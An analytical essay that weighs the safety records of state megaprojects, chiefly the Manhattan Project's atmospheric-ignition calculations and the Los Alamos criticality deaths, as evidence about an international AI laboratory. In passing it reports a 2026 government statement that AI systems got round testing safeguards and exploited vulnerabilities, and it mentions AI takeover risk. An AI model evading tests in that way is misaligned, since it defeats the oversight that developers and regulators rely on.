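# Safety culture in state and intergovernmental megaprojects as evidence about an international AI project

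## What is being asked, and what safety culture means

An international AI laboratory would be an organisation that several governments own or direct and that itself builds frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. Governments have run large and dangerous technical programmes before, including the American atomic bomb project, the Soviet nuclear power industry, the Space Shuttle and the European particle physics laboratory CERN. These programmes' safety records differ widely. The question here is what we can infer from those records about an AI laboratory that governments own or direct.

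People who have written about such a laboratory disagree on whether government ownership would make it more careful or less. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, tentatively favours an international project. In this note, AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. MacAskill compares an international project with a US government project, regulated private companies, and a global project under the United Nations. He sees its main advantage over private companies as the fewer rivals a monopoly would have to race, which would leave more time to deal with misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Its drawbacks compared with a purely American project include more bureaucracy, which could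 let competitors get ahead or end in "incompetence leading to AI takeover". Bureaucracy and worse decision-making are also among his main hesitations about preferring an international project to well-regulated private development.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, is more hopeful about public ownership. According to CFG's *Frontier AI Initiative*, a publicly backed European laboratory would escape the commercial and geopolitical pressure to "release or perish" that leading AI companies face, and so would be free to pursue groundbreaking research rather than near-term capabilities. Concluding that the laboratory would also be safer requires a further assumption that people take more care when they are not in a hurry.

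That step is plausible, but it depends on the race ending. Governments race one another too, and a laboratory owned by some of them would still have rivals unless everyone else stopped or fell far behind. MacAskill accepts this and expects much of the gain to come from the monopoly. Nuclear history gives some reason to doubt that a lead would last. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes how Soviet spies got through the security of the American bomb project. Ord concludes that even with similar security, the key ideas behind powerful AI would leak, and rival teams would stay close enough to leave little time for safety work.

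### Joint laboratories and oversight bodies

The idea of international ownership of a dangerous technology predates AI. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, under which an international organisation would have controlled the raw materials of nuclear fission and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The plan failed, and Hatz reports several explanations from the literature, including Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty and a Soviet belief that the plan would cement American dominance.

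*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes three recent proposals that would reserve the riskiest AI development for one joint institution. Two of them set the limit by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Tolga Bilge's Joint AI Safety Laboratory would have the sole right to build models above 10²³ FLOP, and no one, including the laboratory, could exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵. The lower threshold is a hundredth of the 10²⁵ FLOP above which the European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk". Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil set the threshold for their Multinational AGI Consortium at 10²⁴ FLOP. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues define their thresholds by risk instead. Their joint laboratory would handle models above a "tolerable" level of risk, and "unacceptable" models would be banned until adequate safety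 and control mechanisms existed.

All three combine the laboratory with a prohibition on everyone else, and the prohibition, not the laboratory, would end the race. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty rather than a joint laboratory. Under the treaty, a network of national AI safety institutes would audit developers and could order a pause.

CFG's *Building CERN for AI* estimates that a public laboratory would need €30–35 billion in its first three years. European governments have so far agreed to something much smaller. On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, together with the European Commission, launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). It pools public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept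 pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reported that the laboratory is to be a non-profit and that private partners have committed €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion and says work will start in the second quarter of 2027. Earlier plans for a European frontier laboratory gave priority to agentic AI (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) and to models of the physical world, according to MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*.

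EFAI is the nearest thing to an international AI laboratory in late 2026, though it fits the description only in part because it is a public-private venture. It also does little to support the argument about racing. One of its purposes, according to Telecompaper, is to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers. Those providers will go on building models whatever EFAI does, so EFAI adds another competitor. Elsewhere, governments have only begun to talk. In the Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026), ministers of the two countries agreed to explore collaboration on frontier models designed with safety as a founding principle.

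Calls for an oversight body are more common than proposals to build AI jointly, and the two are easily confused. In September 2026 leaders and ministers of 21 countries, with the European Commission, issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They wrote that they had recently seen AI systems get round testing safeguards and exploit vulnerabilities. As Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), the signatories want mandatory testing before release, assessment by outside experts, and shared reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to consider a new international body, which would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds, but would not build AI itself. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and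 India did not sign, although France helped to launch EFAI ten weeks later.

The heads of the leading companies have also asked for oversight. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each published a plan for regulation, and Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that all three want independent testing and an American-led body. But at the UN meetings in September, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, as Aguirre noted in *Statement* (2026). The kind of joint laboratory MacAskill wants, with the United States as a member, therefore has poor prospects for now. MacAskill works out the details anyway because some event might suddenly change political sentiment.

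Staff at a laboratory must weigh safety every day against deadlines, budgets and the results they have to deliver, while an inspectorate has none of these to protect. The record of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as an inspector is therefore weak evidence about how an international laboratory would behave. The records of organisations that built and operated dangerous things are more relevant.

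### Safety culture

The term "safety culture" comes from nuclear power. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the IAEA, used the phrase in its report on the accident. Nuclear specialists quickly adopted the term but did not agree on its meaning, so in 1991 INSAG published another report, *Safety Culture*, to define it. *Safety Culture* defines the term as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensures that safety issues at a nuclear plant get the attention their significance warrants, "as an overriding priority".

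INSAG divided safety culture into two parts. The first is a framework that management supplies, with a stated policy, clear responsibilities, and enough money and staff. The second is how people at every level respond to that framework. INSAG asked individuals for a questioning attitude, a rigorous and prudent approach to the work, and good communication. The 1991 report also applied the idea to governments and regulators, which makes it useful for programmes in which the state is owner, operator and sometimes inspector.

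Outside nuclear plants, a looser definition is more useful. Safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety against its other goals. It is easiest to see when safety conflicts with one of those goals. If an engineer reports a fault a week before a deadline, for instance, the test is whether someone with authority listens and can stop the work. Habits can also decay without anyone deciding to lower standards. Staff may come to treat a known fault as normal because it has not yet caused a disaster, which sociologists call normalization of deviance.

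Judging safety culture by outcomes risks circular reasoning. Investigators who arrive after an explosion will nearly always find attitudes to criticise, while an organisation that has merely been lucky gets credit for a good culture. If the accident is the only evidence of a bad culture, the culture cannot explain the accident. A fair judgement has to rest on evidence from before anyone knew the outcome, such as which warnings people received, what they spent on checking, and whom they allowed to say no.

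### Two theories of accidents

Researchers disagree about how much safety culture can achieve. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who had studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will produce serious accidents however well people run them. These technologies are interactively complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot readily see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another quickly, with little slack in which to intervene. Perrow argued that in such systems small failures will sooner or later combine into a large one, and that extra safety devices help less than expected because each one adds complexity. Managing complexity requires people on the spot to use their own judgement, while managing tight coupling requires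 central control and rehearsed obedience, and Perrow doubted that one organisation could provide both. If he is right, the choice of technology matters more than the choice of owner.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, started from the opposite observation, that some organisations run complex and tightly coupled systems for years with very few serious accidents. From the 1980s the group studied how they do it. Its cases included US Navy aircraft carriers, American air traffic control and the private electricity company Pacific Gas and Electric. In these "high-reliability organisations" leaders prioritised safety, people checked one another's work, and staff trained constantly. In an emergency, authority passed to whoever knew most, regardless of rank. Since the cases included both public and private bodies, the research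 suggests that either kind can be reliable. But these organisations had practised the same operations thousands of times and could learn from small errors. A laboratory building a new kind of AI system may not have those advantages.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a series of close calls, some of which the safety arrangements themselves had helped to cause, and judged that Perrow's theory explained them better. No weapon had ever detonated by accident, so a count of disasters alone would have missed these close calls and made the record look like a success for high reliability.

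### How a record counts as evidence

A safety record should change someone's mind about state ownership only if that record is more likely under one form of ownership than under another. Bayes' rule makes this exact. Take two hypotheses:

- A: state ownership makes serious accidents more likely.
- B: ownership makes no difference.

The rule is then:

odds on A after seeing the record = odds on A before × (probability of the record if A is true ÷ probability of the record if B is true)

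The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves opinion where it was.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 20% of private operators in hazardous industries have a serious accident within thirty years. Hypothesis B then predicts 20% for state-run programmes too, while hypothesis A, let us say, predicts 40%. A state-run programme that had an accident gives a likelihood ratio of 0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 2 in favour of A. One that had none gives 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75, which counts mildly against A. If two of five independent state-run programmes had accidents, the combined ratio is 2² × 0.75³, or about 1.7. A person who began at even odds should now put the probability of A at about 63%, a modest shift for 150 programme-years of history.

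The accident rate of private operators matters as much in this calculation as that of state-run programmes. If private operators had had accidents at a rate of 40%, hypothesis B would also predict 40% for state-run programmes, and an accident in one of them would favour neither hypothesis. We therefore cannot treat Chernobyl as evidence against state ownership without comparing it with the record of private operators.

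Choosing cases by their outcomes can make the result worthless. Suppose a writer picks five state-run programmes because each had a famous disaster. Each is certain to contain a disaster whichever hypothesis is true, so the correct ratio is 1 ÷ 1 for each case, and all five together should leave the odds unchanged. Multiplying the ratios as before would wrongly give 2⁵ = 32 and turn even odds into a probability of 97% for A. Choosing only successes leads to the same mistake in the other direction, and critics can fairly raise this against the Berkeley group, which sought organisations with good records.

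Secrecy also distorts the count because governments can hide accidents. If states conceal half of their serious accidents under either hypothesis, the chance that a state-run programme shows no accident becomes 80% under A and 90% under B. The ratio for a clean record rises from 0.75 to about 0.89, so a clean record from a secretive state is still evidence of safety, but weaker.

The programmes cited most often in this debate include successes as well as disasters, but they are not a random sample and are too few to yield an accident rate. Their details are more useful. Suppose inquiries find that officials had kept an earlier fault secret from the operators in 60% of accidents at state-run programmes and in 20% of accidents at private ones. Each new state accident involving such secrecy would then favour, by three to one, the view that state ownership makes it more common. Choosing cases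 because they were disasters does not by itself bias this comparison, since both percentages cover only accidents. The comparison supports a claim about how state programmes go wrong, which is narrower than a claim about how often they do.

Findings about reactors or rockets may not apply to AI. Critics of the nuclear comparison, whom Hatz cites, point out that AI is general-purpose, hard to detect, and developed mainly by private companies. Hatz replies that history can still supply concepts, cautionary lessons and ambitious proposals even if the two technologies are not closely alike. Using history to make predictions requires more similarity, but mainly in the mechanism behind the finding. For example, if secrecy kept warnings from reactor operators, that finding is relevant to any AI laboratory that would keep similar secrets from its own staff. The project in the Forethought note might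 well do this, since it would have very strong information security.

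## The Manhattan Project's calculations on igniting the atmosphere

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The US Army directed it, and universities and companies did much of the work under contract. In the summer of 1942 some of its physicists asked whether the bomb they were planning might start a nuclear reaction in the air and end life on Earth. They calculated that it would not, and the first test went ahead in July 1945.

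How well the project's scientists handled the ignition question depends on how much they had worked out by July 1945 and who had checked it, which the outcome alone cannot show.

### From Berkeley to the Trinity test

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as those of uranium. At Berkeley in 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer and a handful of other physicists were considering whether the heat of such a bomb could make deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, undergo fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. Edward Teller asked what the same heat would do to the air. Nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, so they rarely fuse unless a very high temperature makes them collide at great speed. If nitrogen nuclei near the bomb fused and released enough energy to heat the next layer of air to the same temperature, the reaction could spread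 around the world.

Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel by train to see his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago and was on holiday in Michigan. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) dates the trip to the summer of 1942. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates it to July 1943, but the physicist Hans Bethe, who was at Berkeley, remembered it as 1942. Compton later wrote in a memoir that he and Oppenheimer decided they needed further experiments to confirm that a runaway reaction could not happen.

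Bethe, a leading authority on fusion, meanwhile did his own calculation. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalled finding the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and said that Teller was soon convinced, as was Oppenheimer when he returned from Michigan. In an earlier interview, quoted by Nautilus, Bethe said that Teller had made unjustified assumptions, that he himself had disbelieved the idea "from the first minute", and that in Oppenheimer's place he would not have bothered to make the trip.

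The physicists nevertheless returned to the question at Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory that opened in New Mexico in 1943 with Oppenheimer as director. Teller set Emil Konopinski to work on it. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei would always undergo the most energetic reaction available, at the highest rate theoretically possible. Even at a temperature of 3 million electronvolts (about 35 billion kelvin), the reaction fell short of sustaining itself by a factor of 60. That temperature was about a hundred times what they thought would start a deuterium reaction, and a fission bomb would be cooler still.

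We know these wartime figures from David Hawkins's postwar technical history of the laboratory. Konopinski and Teller apparently also wrote a report in 1943, but only references to it have surfaced. So there is good evidence that the physicists had an answer before the test, but much less evidence of how they reached it.

According to Wiescher and Langanke, the physicists also had no experimental data on how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse, the reaction they feared, so nobody could strictly call ignition impossible. The experiments that Compton and Oppenheimer had thought necessary in 1942 did not take place before the test. In an October 1945 letter to Enrico Fermi about the proposed hydrogen bomb, Teller wrote that the risks had been greater at the first test because the physicists had then relied on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb and had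 a motive to make it look safe by comparison, but his remark is consistent with the lack of data.

By the time of the Trinity test, most of those present treated ignition as a joke. Fermi offered to take bets on it. Bethe told Horgan that his own worry that morning was that the bomb would fizzle, because he had helped design the device that started the chain reaction. James Conant, who advised the general in charge of the project, saw a brighter and longer flash than he expected, and his first thought was that the atmosphere had ignited.

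### The report of 1946

The only detailed calculation now available dates from August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity. It is in LA-602, a secret report in which Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller explained why a nuclear explosion should not ignite the air. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who worked on high pressures, had raised a similar alarm that spring about an underwater bomb test. Bridgman admitted he knew little nuclear physics but thought the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak" to an outsider. The warning reached General Leslie Groves, the head of the project. It may have prompted LA-602, though no known document records this.

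Konopinski, Marvin and Teller began from the principle that a reaction can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. They defined the "safety factor" as the rate of energy loss divided by the rate of gain, so the reaction dies out if the factor is above 1.

The reaction they considered most dangerous was

nitrogen-14 + nitrogen-14 → magnesium-24 + helium-4 + 17.7 MeV.

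Oxygen nuclei are more stable than nitrogen nuclei and would yield little energy. Two nitrogen nuclei can also react in ways that release less than 17.7 MeV, but the authors assumed that every reaction released the full amount. Their stated policy was to exaggerate the danger wherever they were unsure.

They applied the same policy to the cross section, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another. With no measurements to use, they took the geometrical size of the nuclei, about 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), which amounts to assuming that any two nitrogen nuclei that touch will fuse. Experiments with neutrons and helium nuclei striking nitrogen had found peak cross sections of only about an eighth of a barn. They ran the calculation twice, once with 2 barns at every energy and once with a smaller figure at low energies to allow for the repulsion between nuclei.

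For the version with a constant cross section, the gain is

energy gained per nitrogen nucleus per second = ½ × n × σ × v × 17.7 MeV,

where n is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre of air (4 × 10¹⁹), σ is the cross section and v is the average speed at which nuclei approach one another. The half prevents each collision from counting twice. At a temperature of 10 MeV, v is about 1.9 × 10⁹ centimetres per second, and each nucleus gains about 1.3 million MeV per second.

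The losses come mainly from electrons. Hot nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them, and an electron that swerves past a nucleus gives off X-rays called bremsstrahlung, or braking radiation. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes. To find how much escapes, "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" calculates the temperature at which the electrons would radiate energy as fast as the nuclei supplied it.

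Losses exceeded gains at every temperature, and by a factor of thousands at lower temperatures once the calculation allowed for repulsion. But the safety factor fell as the temperature rose, to a minimum of about 1.6 just above 10 MeV. The paper called this disquieting. The wartime safety factor was 60, and the lower temperature used in that calculation, 3 MeV, does not explain the difference. In the formula above, the gain at 3 MeV is a little over half the gain at 10 MeV, while the losses cannot be higher than at 10 MeV, so the safety factor at 3 MeV is at most 3. The wartime physicists must have allowed for larger losses, perhaps by assuming that the electrons would be as hot as the nuclei.

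A bomb could not produce the conditions that either figure describes. A temperature of 10 MeV is about 116 billion kelvin, but a nuclear explosion heats the air to a few million, according to Wiescher and Langanke.

The bomb would also have to heat a large volume of air. The helium nuclei from the reaction travel about 57 metres through air before they stop, so in a smaller fireball they would carry their energy out of the hot region. A sphere of air with that radius contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. Each needs an average of 15 MeV to reach a temperature of 10 MeV, so the total is 6 × 10³² MeV, or the energy of about 23,000 megatons of TNT. That is more than a million times the yield of the Trinity bomb. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" also estimates that at most 1% of a fission bomb's energy could heat the air in this way, so the bomb would fall short by a factor of more than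 a hundred million.

This part of the argument is weaker for hydrogen bombs. If the nitrogen turned into carbon and oxygen instead, the products would stop sooner, and a sphere of 7 metres would be enough. The same arithmetic then gives about 42 megatons, less than the 50 megatons of the bomb the Soviet Union exploded in 1961. But this reaction releases less energy, so losses to radiation would more easily exceed it. According to the paper, X-rays crossing a large fireball would also collide with hot electrons and carry off still more energy, an effect that grows with the size of the fireball.

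"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" ends less confidently than it begins. It leaves open a distant possibility that "some other less simple mode of burning" might keep going. Even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres, it warns, might cause enough shock and radioactive contamination to be a worldwide catastrophe. It calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

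In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure such reactions and found that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than LA-602 had assumed. The true cross section probably never exceeds 1 barn. The gain is proportional to the cross section, so this at least doubles the minimum safety factor, to more than 3. In an interview for Web of Stories, Teller said that the Oak Ridge measurements and later calculations by Lowell Wood had reduced the chance of ignition from "one in a million" to one in many trillions. Wood and Thomas Weaver published their calculation in 1979. It showed that even the oceans would ignite only if they held twenty times as much deuterium as they do and someone set off a bomb of 20 million megatons.

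### Three in a million

Popular accounts often say that the project's leaders accepted a risk of three in a million. The figure comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, which the novelist Pearl Buck wrote after talking with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculation came out slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of that size would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting later generations.

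There are several reasons to doubt Buck's account. Many of the quotations closely match passages in Compton's memoir, published three years earlier, and Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place. Buck had no scientific training, and Bethe thought she had completely misunderstood Compton. No known calculation gives a probability that could be the source of the figure. LA-602 gives a ratio of energy loss to energy gain, and converting a safety factor of 1.6 into odds would require an estimate of how wrong the inputs might be. The figure has also changed in retelling, with Horgan giving it as one in three million.

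In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated the figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and warned that a bomb might still ignite the air or the sea. Bethe replied that "ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", as Inside Science reports. Bethe was right about the physics, since nitrogen either sustains the reaction or does not. But in 1942 nobody knew all the relevant physics, and a person deciding whether to test a bomb would reasonably ask how likely the calculation was to be wrong. Teller's "one in a million" seems to be an estimate of that likelihood, though he gave it decades later and did not say how he reached it.

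If Compton did set a threshold, it is hard to see how he could have applied it. Bethe told Horgan that Compton, the senior official who first heard the warning, never saw Bethe's calculation or Konopinski's better one, and so kept worrying after the physicists at Los Alamos had stopped. Bethe was recalling events from almost fifty years earlier and may have misremembered.

### Who checked the calculation

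Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits the physicists with taking Teller's worry seriously and putting excellent people on it, but criticizes the conditions in which they worked. Because of wartime secrecy, nobody outside the project reviewed the calculation, so it received less outside scrutiny than an ordinary academic paper. The physicists wanted their country to have the bomb, which made them prone to motivated reasoning. Ord also objects that a few scientists in one country settled a question that concerned everyone alive.

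Ord thinks the project could have checked its calculations better without giving up secrecy. It could have appointed a red team to make the strongest possible case against going ahead. It could also have asked a separate team of physicists to analyse the problem from scratch, to see whether they found the same reasons for thinking the test safe.

Some checking of this kind happened informally. Bethe was sceptical of Teller's idea and found faults in his assumptions, and Teller, who had raised the alarm, had Konopinski go over the problem again. Scientists at Los Alamos had objected to the Army's practice of telling people only what they needed for their own tasks, and the Army let them talk freely inside the laboratory in exchange for stricter controls on contact with outsiders. That arrangement allowed Bethe and Teller to argue, but it kept their arguments from anyone without a stake in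 the bomb. Secrecy continued to limit discussion after the war. Wiescher and Langanke report that Alexander Zucker, who helped to measure the nitrogen reaction at Oak Ridge, said that for security reasons nobody told the experimenters directly why the data mattered.

Other errors from the same years suggest that a separate team would have been worth having. Ord describes how the Americans spent two years assuming that a uranium bomb would use slow neutrons, which would have produced a fizzle, until British physicists pointed out the mistake. The British had mismeasured graphite and ruled it out for reactors, and the Americans corrected them. German physicists made the same mistake about graphite but had nobody to correct them, and they never found out. None of these points was especially difficult, but each team had kept trusting an early result. An AI laboratory owned by several governments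 could get this kind of correction by having one member's scientists repeat another's safety analysis, provided its security rules let them see the evidence.

German leaders handled the question of a runaway reaction no better. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled in his memoirs asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a fission reaction would certainly stay under control, and getting no final answer. Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of turning the Earth into a glowing star, Speer wrote, though he sometimes joked about it. The question therefore reached Germany's head of state unanswered, whereas in the American accounts it went no higher than Compton. According to Nautilus, the German programme languished because its scientists doubted that they could finish a weapon in time to affect the war. Speer's story does not show that fear of a catastrophe stopped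 it.

The best defence of the American physicists is that their conclusion did not depend on precise numbers. The bomb fell so far short of the temperature and energy needed to ignite the atmosphere that they could have been wrong about the cross section by a large factor and still been right about Trinity.

Ord answers with the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test of 1954. Its designers at Los Alamos predicted a yield of 5 megatons and got about three times that. The fuel contained both lithium-6 and lithium-7, and they had assumed that only the lithium-6 would contribute to the explosion. But fast neutrons also split the lithium-7, producing tritium, a powerful fusion fuel, and the lithium-7 supplied more energy than the lithium-6. The explosion spread radiation over a much larger area than planned. The designers had spent longer on this calculation than the wartime physicists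 had on theirs, and they knew more about fusion. Ord argues that a decision about human survival requires less than a 1% chance of a major error in the calculation, and that Castle Bravo makes it hard to be that confident about the work of 1942–45.

The figures in LA-602 allow a rough test of this objection. If LA-602 had missed a reaction and so underestimated the energy gain by a factor of three, as happened at Castle Bravo, its minimum safety factor would drop from 1.6 to about 0.5, and by this calculation the air could burn. But this would be true only at temperatures near 10 MeV. At the temperatures a bomb produces, radiation would still remove energy hundreds of times faster than fusion supplied it, so the error would not have made Trinity dangerous.

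The two calculations also had different purposes. The designers of Castle Bravo wanted the actual yield, so leaving out a reaction gave them a wrong answer. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wanted an upper limit and chose each uncertain number to make ignition look easier than it was. This protects against a wrong value for a known quantity, but less so against a process that nobody has thought of. Wiescher and Langanke point to one that the three physicists left out. Neutrons from nuclear explosions turned nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14, and by the 1960s the tests had doubled the share of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. The omission had no bearing on ignition, but it shows that careful physicists could overlook a global effect of their bombs. The chance that a safety argument is itself mistaken became a central issue in the later debate over CERN's collider.

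On balance, the physicists had strong grounds for thinking Trinity was safe, but Ord is right that they should have had someone independent check their calculations. State ownership is only part of the reason they did not. The secrecy came from the Army and the war, and a private company guarding a valuable invention might have been as reluctant to call in outsiders. The case is therefore better evidence about secret projects than about state-run ones.

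### The dispute of 2026

The episode returned to public debate in late July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist.

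Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project in a comment. Zhao wrote that the project's scientists thought they might ignite the oxygen in the atmosphere and ran the test anyway. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Zhao was warning that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

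According to a rebuttal that soon appeared online, the gas in question was nitrogen, and the physicists had dismissed the danger well before the test, so they did not gamble with the world in the way Zhao described. This is correct. But the rebuttal's detailed reassurance relies on the physics in LA-602, a report that did not exist in July 1945 and that ended with a call for more work.

The record partly supports Zhao's broader concern about competition. Compton and Oppenheimer decided in 1942 to press on while the calculations continued, because they feared a German bomb. That decision did little harm, since the test was three years away. It is more troubling that the test went ahead without experiments to measure how readily nitrogen fuses, and that nobody is known to have suggested waiting for them. Los Alamos counted every month of delay as a loss to the war. Haste and secrecy reduced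 the amount of checking, and this proved harmless only because the bomb fell so far short of what ignition would take.

An AI laboratory could not count on a similar margin. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could calculate the worst case because they knew the size of a nitrogen nucleus and how much energy two of them can release. Nobody has comparable limits for what a misaligned AI system might do. Ord notes that people in AI do not even agree on which assumptions are conservative. AI developers tend to think it conservative to assume that progress will be no faster than expected, while safety researchers think it conservative to assume faster progress. Fermi and the physicist Leo Szilard had the same disagreement in 1939 about a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume that a chain reaction would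 happen and take precautions.

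## Worker and public safety in the American bomb programme

Physicists at Los Alamos ruled out the ignition of the atmosphere, but the laboratory also handled plutonium every day, and everyone there knew that this work could kill. Even so, two of its scientists had fatal accidents with the same piece of plutonium, nine months apart, and the laboratory stopped doing the work by hand only after the second.

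### Two deaths at Los Alamos

Plutonium is critical when each fission causes, on average, one more fission. Below that point a chain reaction dies out, and slightly above it the reaction can multiply enormously in a fraction of a second. Some materials bring plutonium closer to that point when placed around it, because they reflect escaping neutrons back in. Experimenters added such material to a bomb core by hand, watching the neutron counters, to find out how much would make the core critical.

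The physicists had already had a warning from a related experiment, in which they dropped a cylinder of enriched uranium through a ring of uranium hydride so that the two went critical for an instant. *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents* (Malenfant, 1996) reports that the observers stood behind a concrete wall and released the cylinder with a cord, but that two of the bursts were still much larger than they expected. Nobody suffered lasting harm. Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, who both later died in criticality accidents, had taken part in these experiments.

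On the night of 21 August 1945 Daghlian went back alone to finish work from earlier in the day. He was stacking 4.4 kg tungsten carbide bricks around a 6.2 kg plutonium sphere. As he moved the last brick over the top, the counters showed that adding it would take the assembly past critical. He drew his hand back, and the brick slipped and fell onto the sphere. He quickly pushed it off, but he had received about 510 rem (a few hundred can kill) and died within a month. An Army guard in the building received about 50 rem.

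The laboratory responded by forbidding anyone to do hazardous experiments alone, but it kept the same experimental method. The rule was sensible, though a colleague could not have caught the brick Daghlian dropped. He had heeded the counters, and he died because the method left no margin for a slip of the hand.

On 21 May 1946 Alvin Graves asked Slotin to demonstrate one of the experiments that Graves was due to do while Slotin was away. Slotin offered to do it "in about two minutes". Raemer Schreiber, who was in the room checking parts for bomb tests, joked that he would leave if it took two minutes but stay if it took half an hour. Slotin began lowering an upper beryllium shell over the same plutonium sphere, with one edge resting on the lower shell and the other on the tip of a screwdriver. The upper shell slipped, and Schreiber saw a blue flash and felt a wave of heat. Slotin flipped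 the shell off at once, which stopped the reaction, but he had received about 2,100 rem and died nine days later. Seven other people received between 37 and 360 rem.

Schreiber wrote a report a week after the accident, while Slotin was still alive. He found that the experiment had nominally complied with the rules. Enough observers were present, the counters were running, and Slotin had used wedges to stop the shell from dropping, although they failed. Schreiber held nearly everyone in the room equally responsible, including himself, because they knew enough to object and had kept quiet. He doubted that new rules would prevent more accidents. He wanted several people to see each plan in advance and each to have the power to veto it. He also wanted an observer at each experiment whose job was to stop anything hazardous, and he suggested moving people to other work as soon as they stopped being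 nervous.

Malenfant concludes that management was negligent over the two oversized bursts and again over Daghlian's accident, because it failed to see the need for effective safety controls. That judgment came fifty years later and may reflect some hindsight. Schreiber's account is stronger evidence about the laboratory's habits. The joke about two minutes shows that people had noticed the haste before anything went wrong, and that their confidence in Slotin kept them from acting on it.

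After Slotin's accident, the laboratory's deputy director suspended all hand assembly until staff could do the work by remote control. Schreiber supported remote control but warned that it would need a fast safety device. Slotin's quick reaction had ended the burst, and a slower machine might have let it become an explosion.

Later accidents supported his doubts about rules, but they also showed how well distance protected operators. In April 1952 two people at Los Alamos independently made the same error in a calculation, and nobody plotted the graph that the rules required. A stack of uranium plates went critical, but the operators were working remotely and received no radiation. Having a separate team repeat the safety calculation, as Ord proposes, would not necessarily have caught the error. In February 1957 a burst about 40 times the size of Slotin's wrecked another uranium assembly,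 but the operators were a quarter of a mile away and received no significant dose.

The laboratory continued its hand experiments after the wartime reason for them had gone. The war is the usual defence of these experiments, and the physicist Hugh Paxton, in a history reprinted in Schlesser's *Nuclear Criticality Safety*, attributed them to "wartime urgency". The pressure was real, since the bomb had to be ready for production as soon as the factories had made enough explosive for it, according to *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961). But an Allied intelligence mission had dispelled fears of a German bomb in 1944 (Gosling, *The Manhattan Project*, 2010). Daghlian's accident came a week after Japan announced its surrender, and Slotin's came nine months after that.

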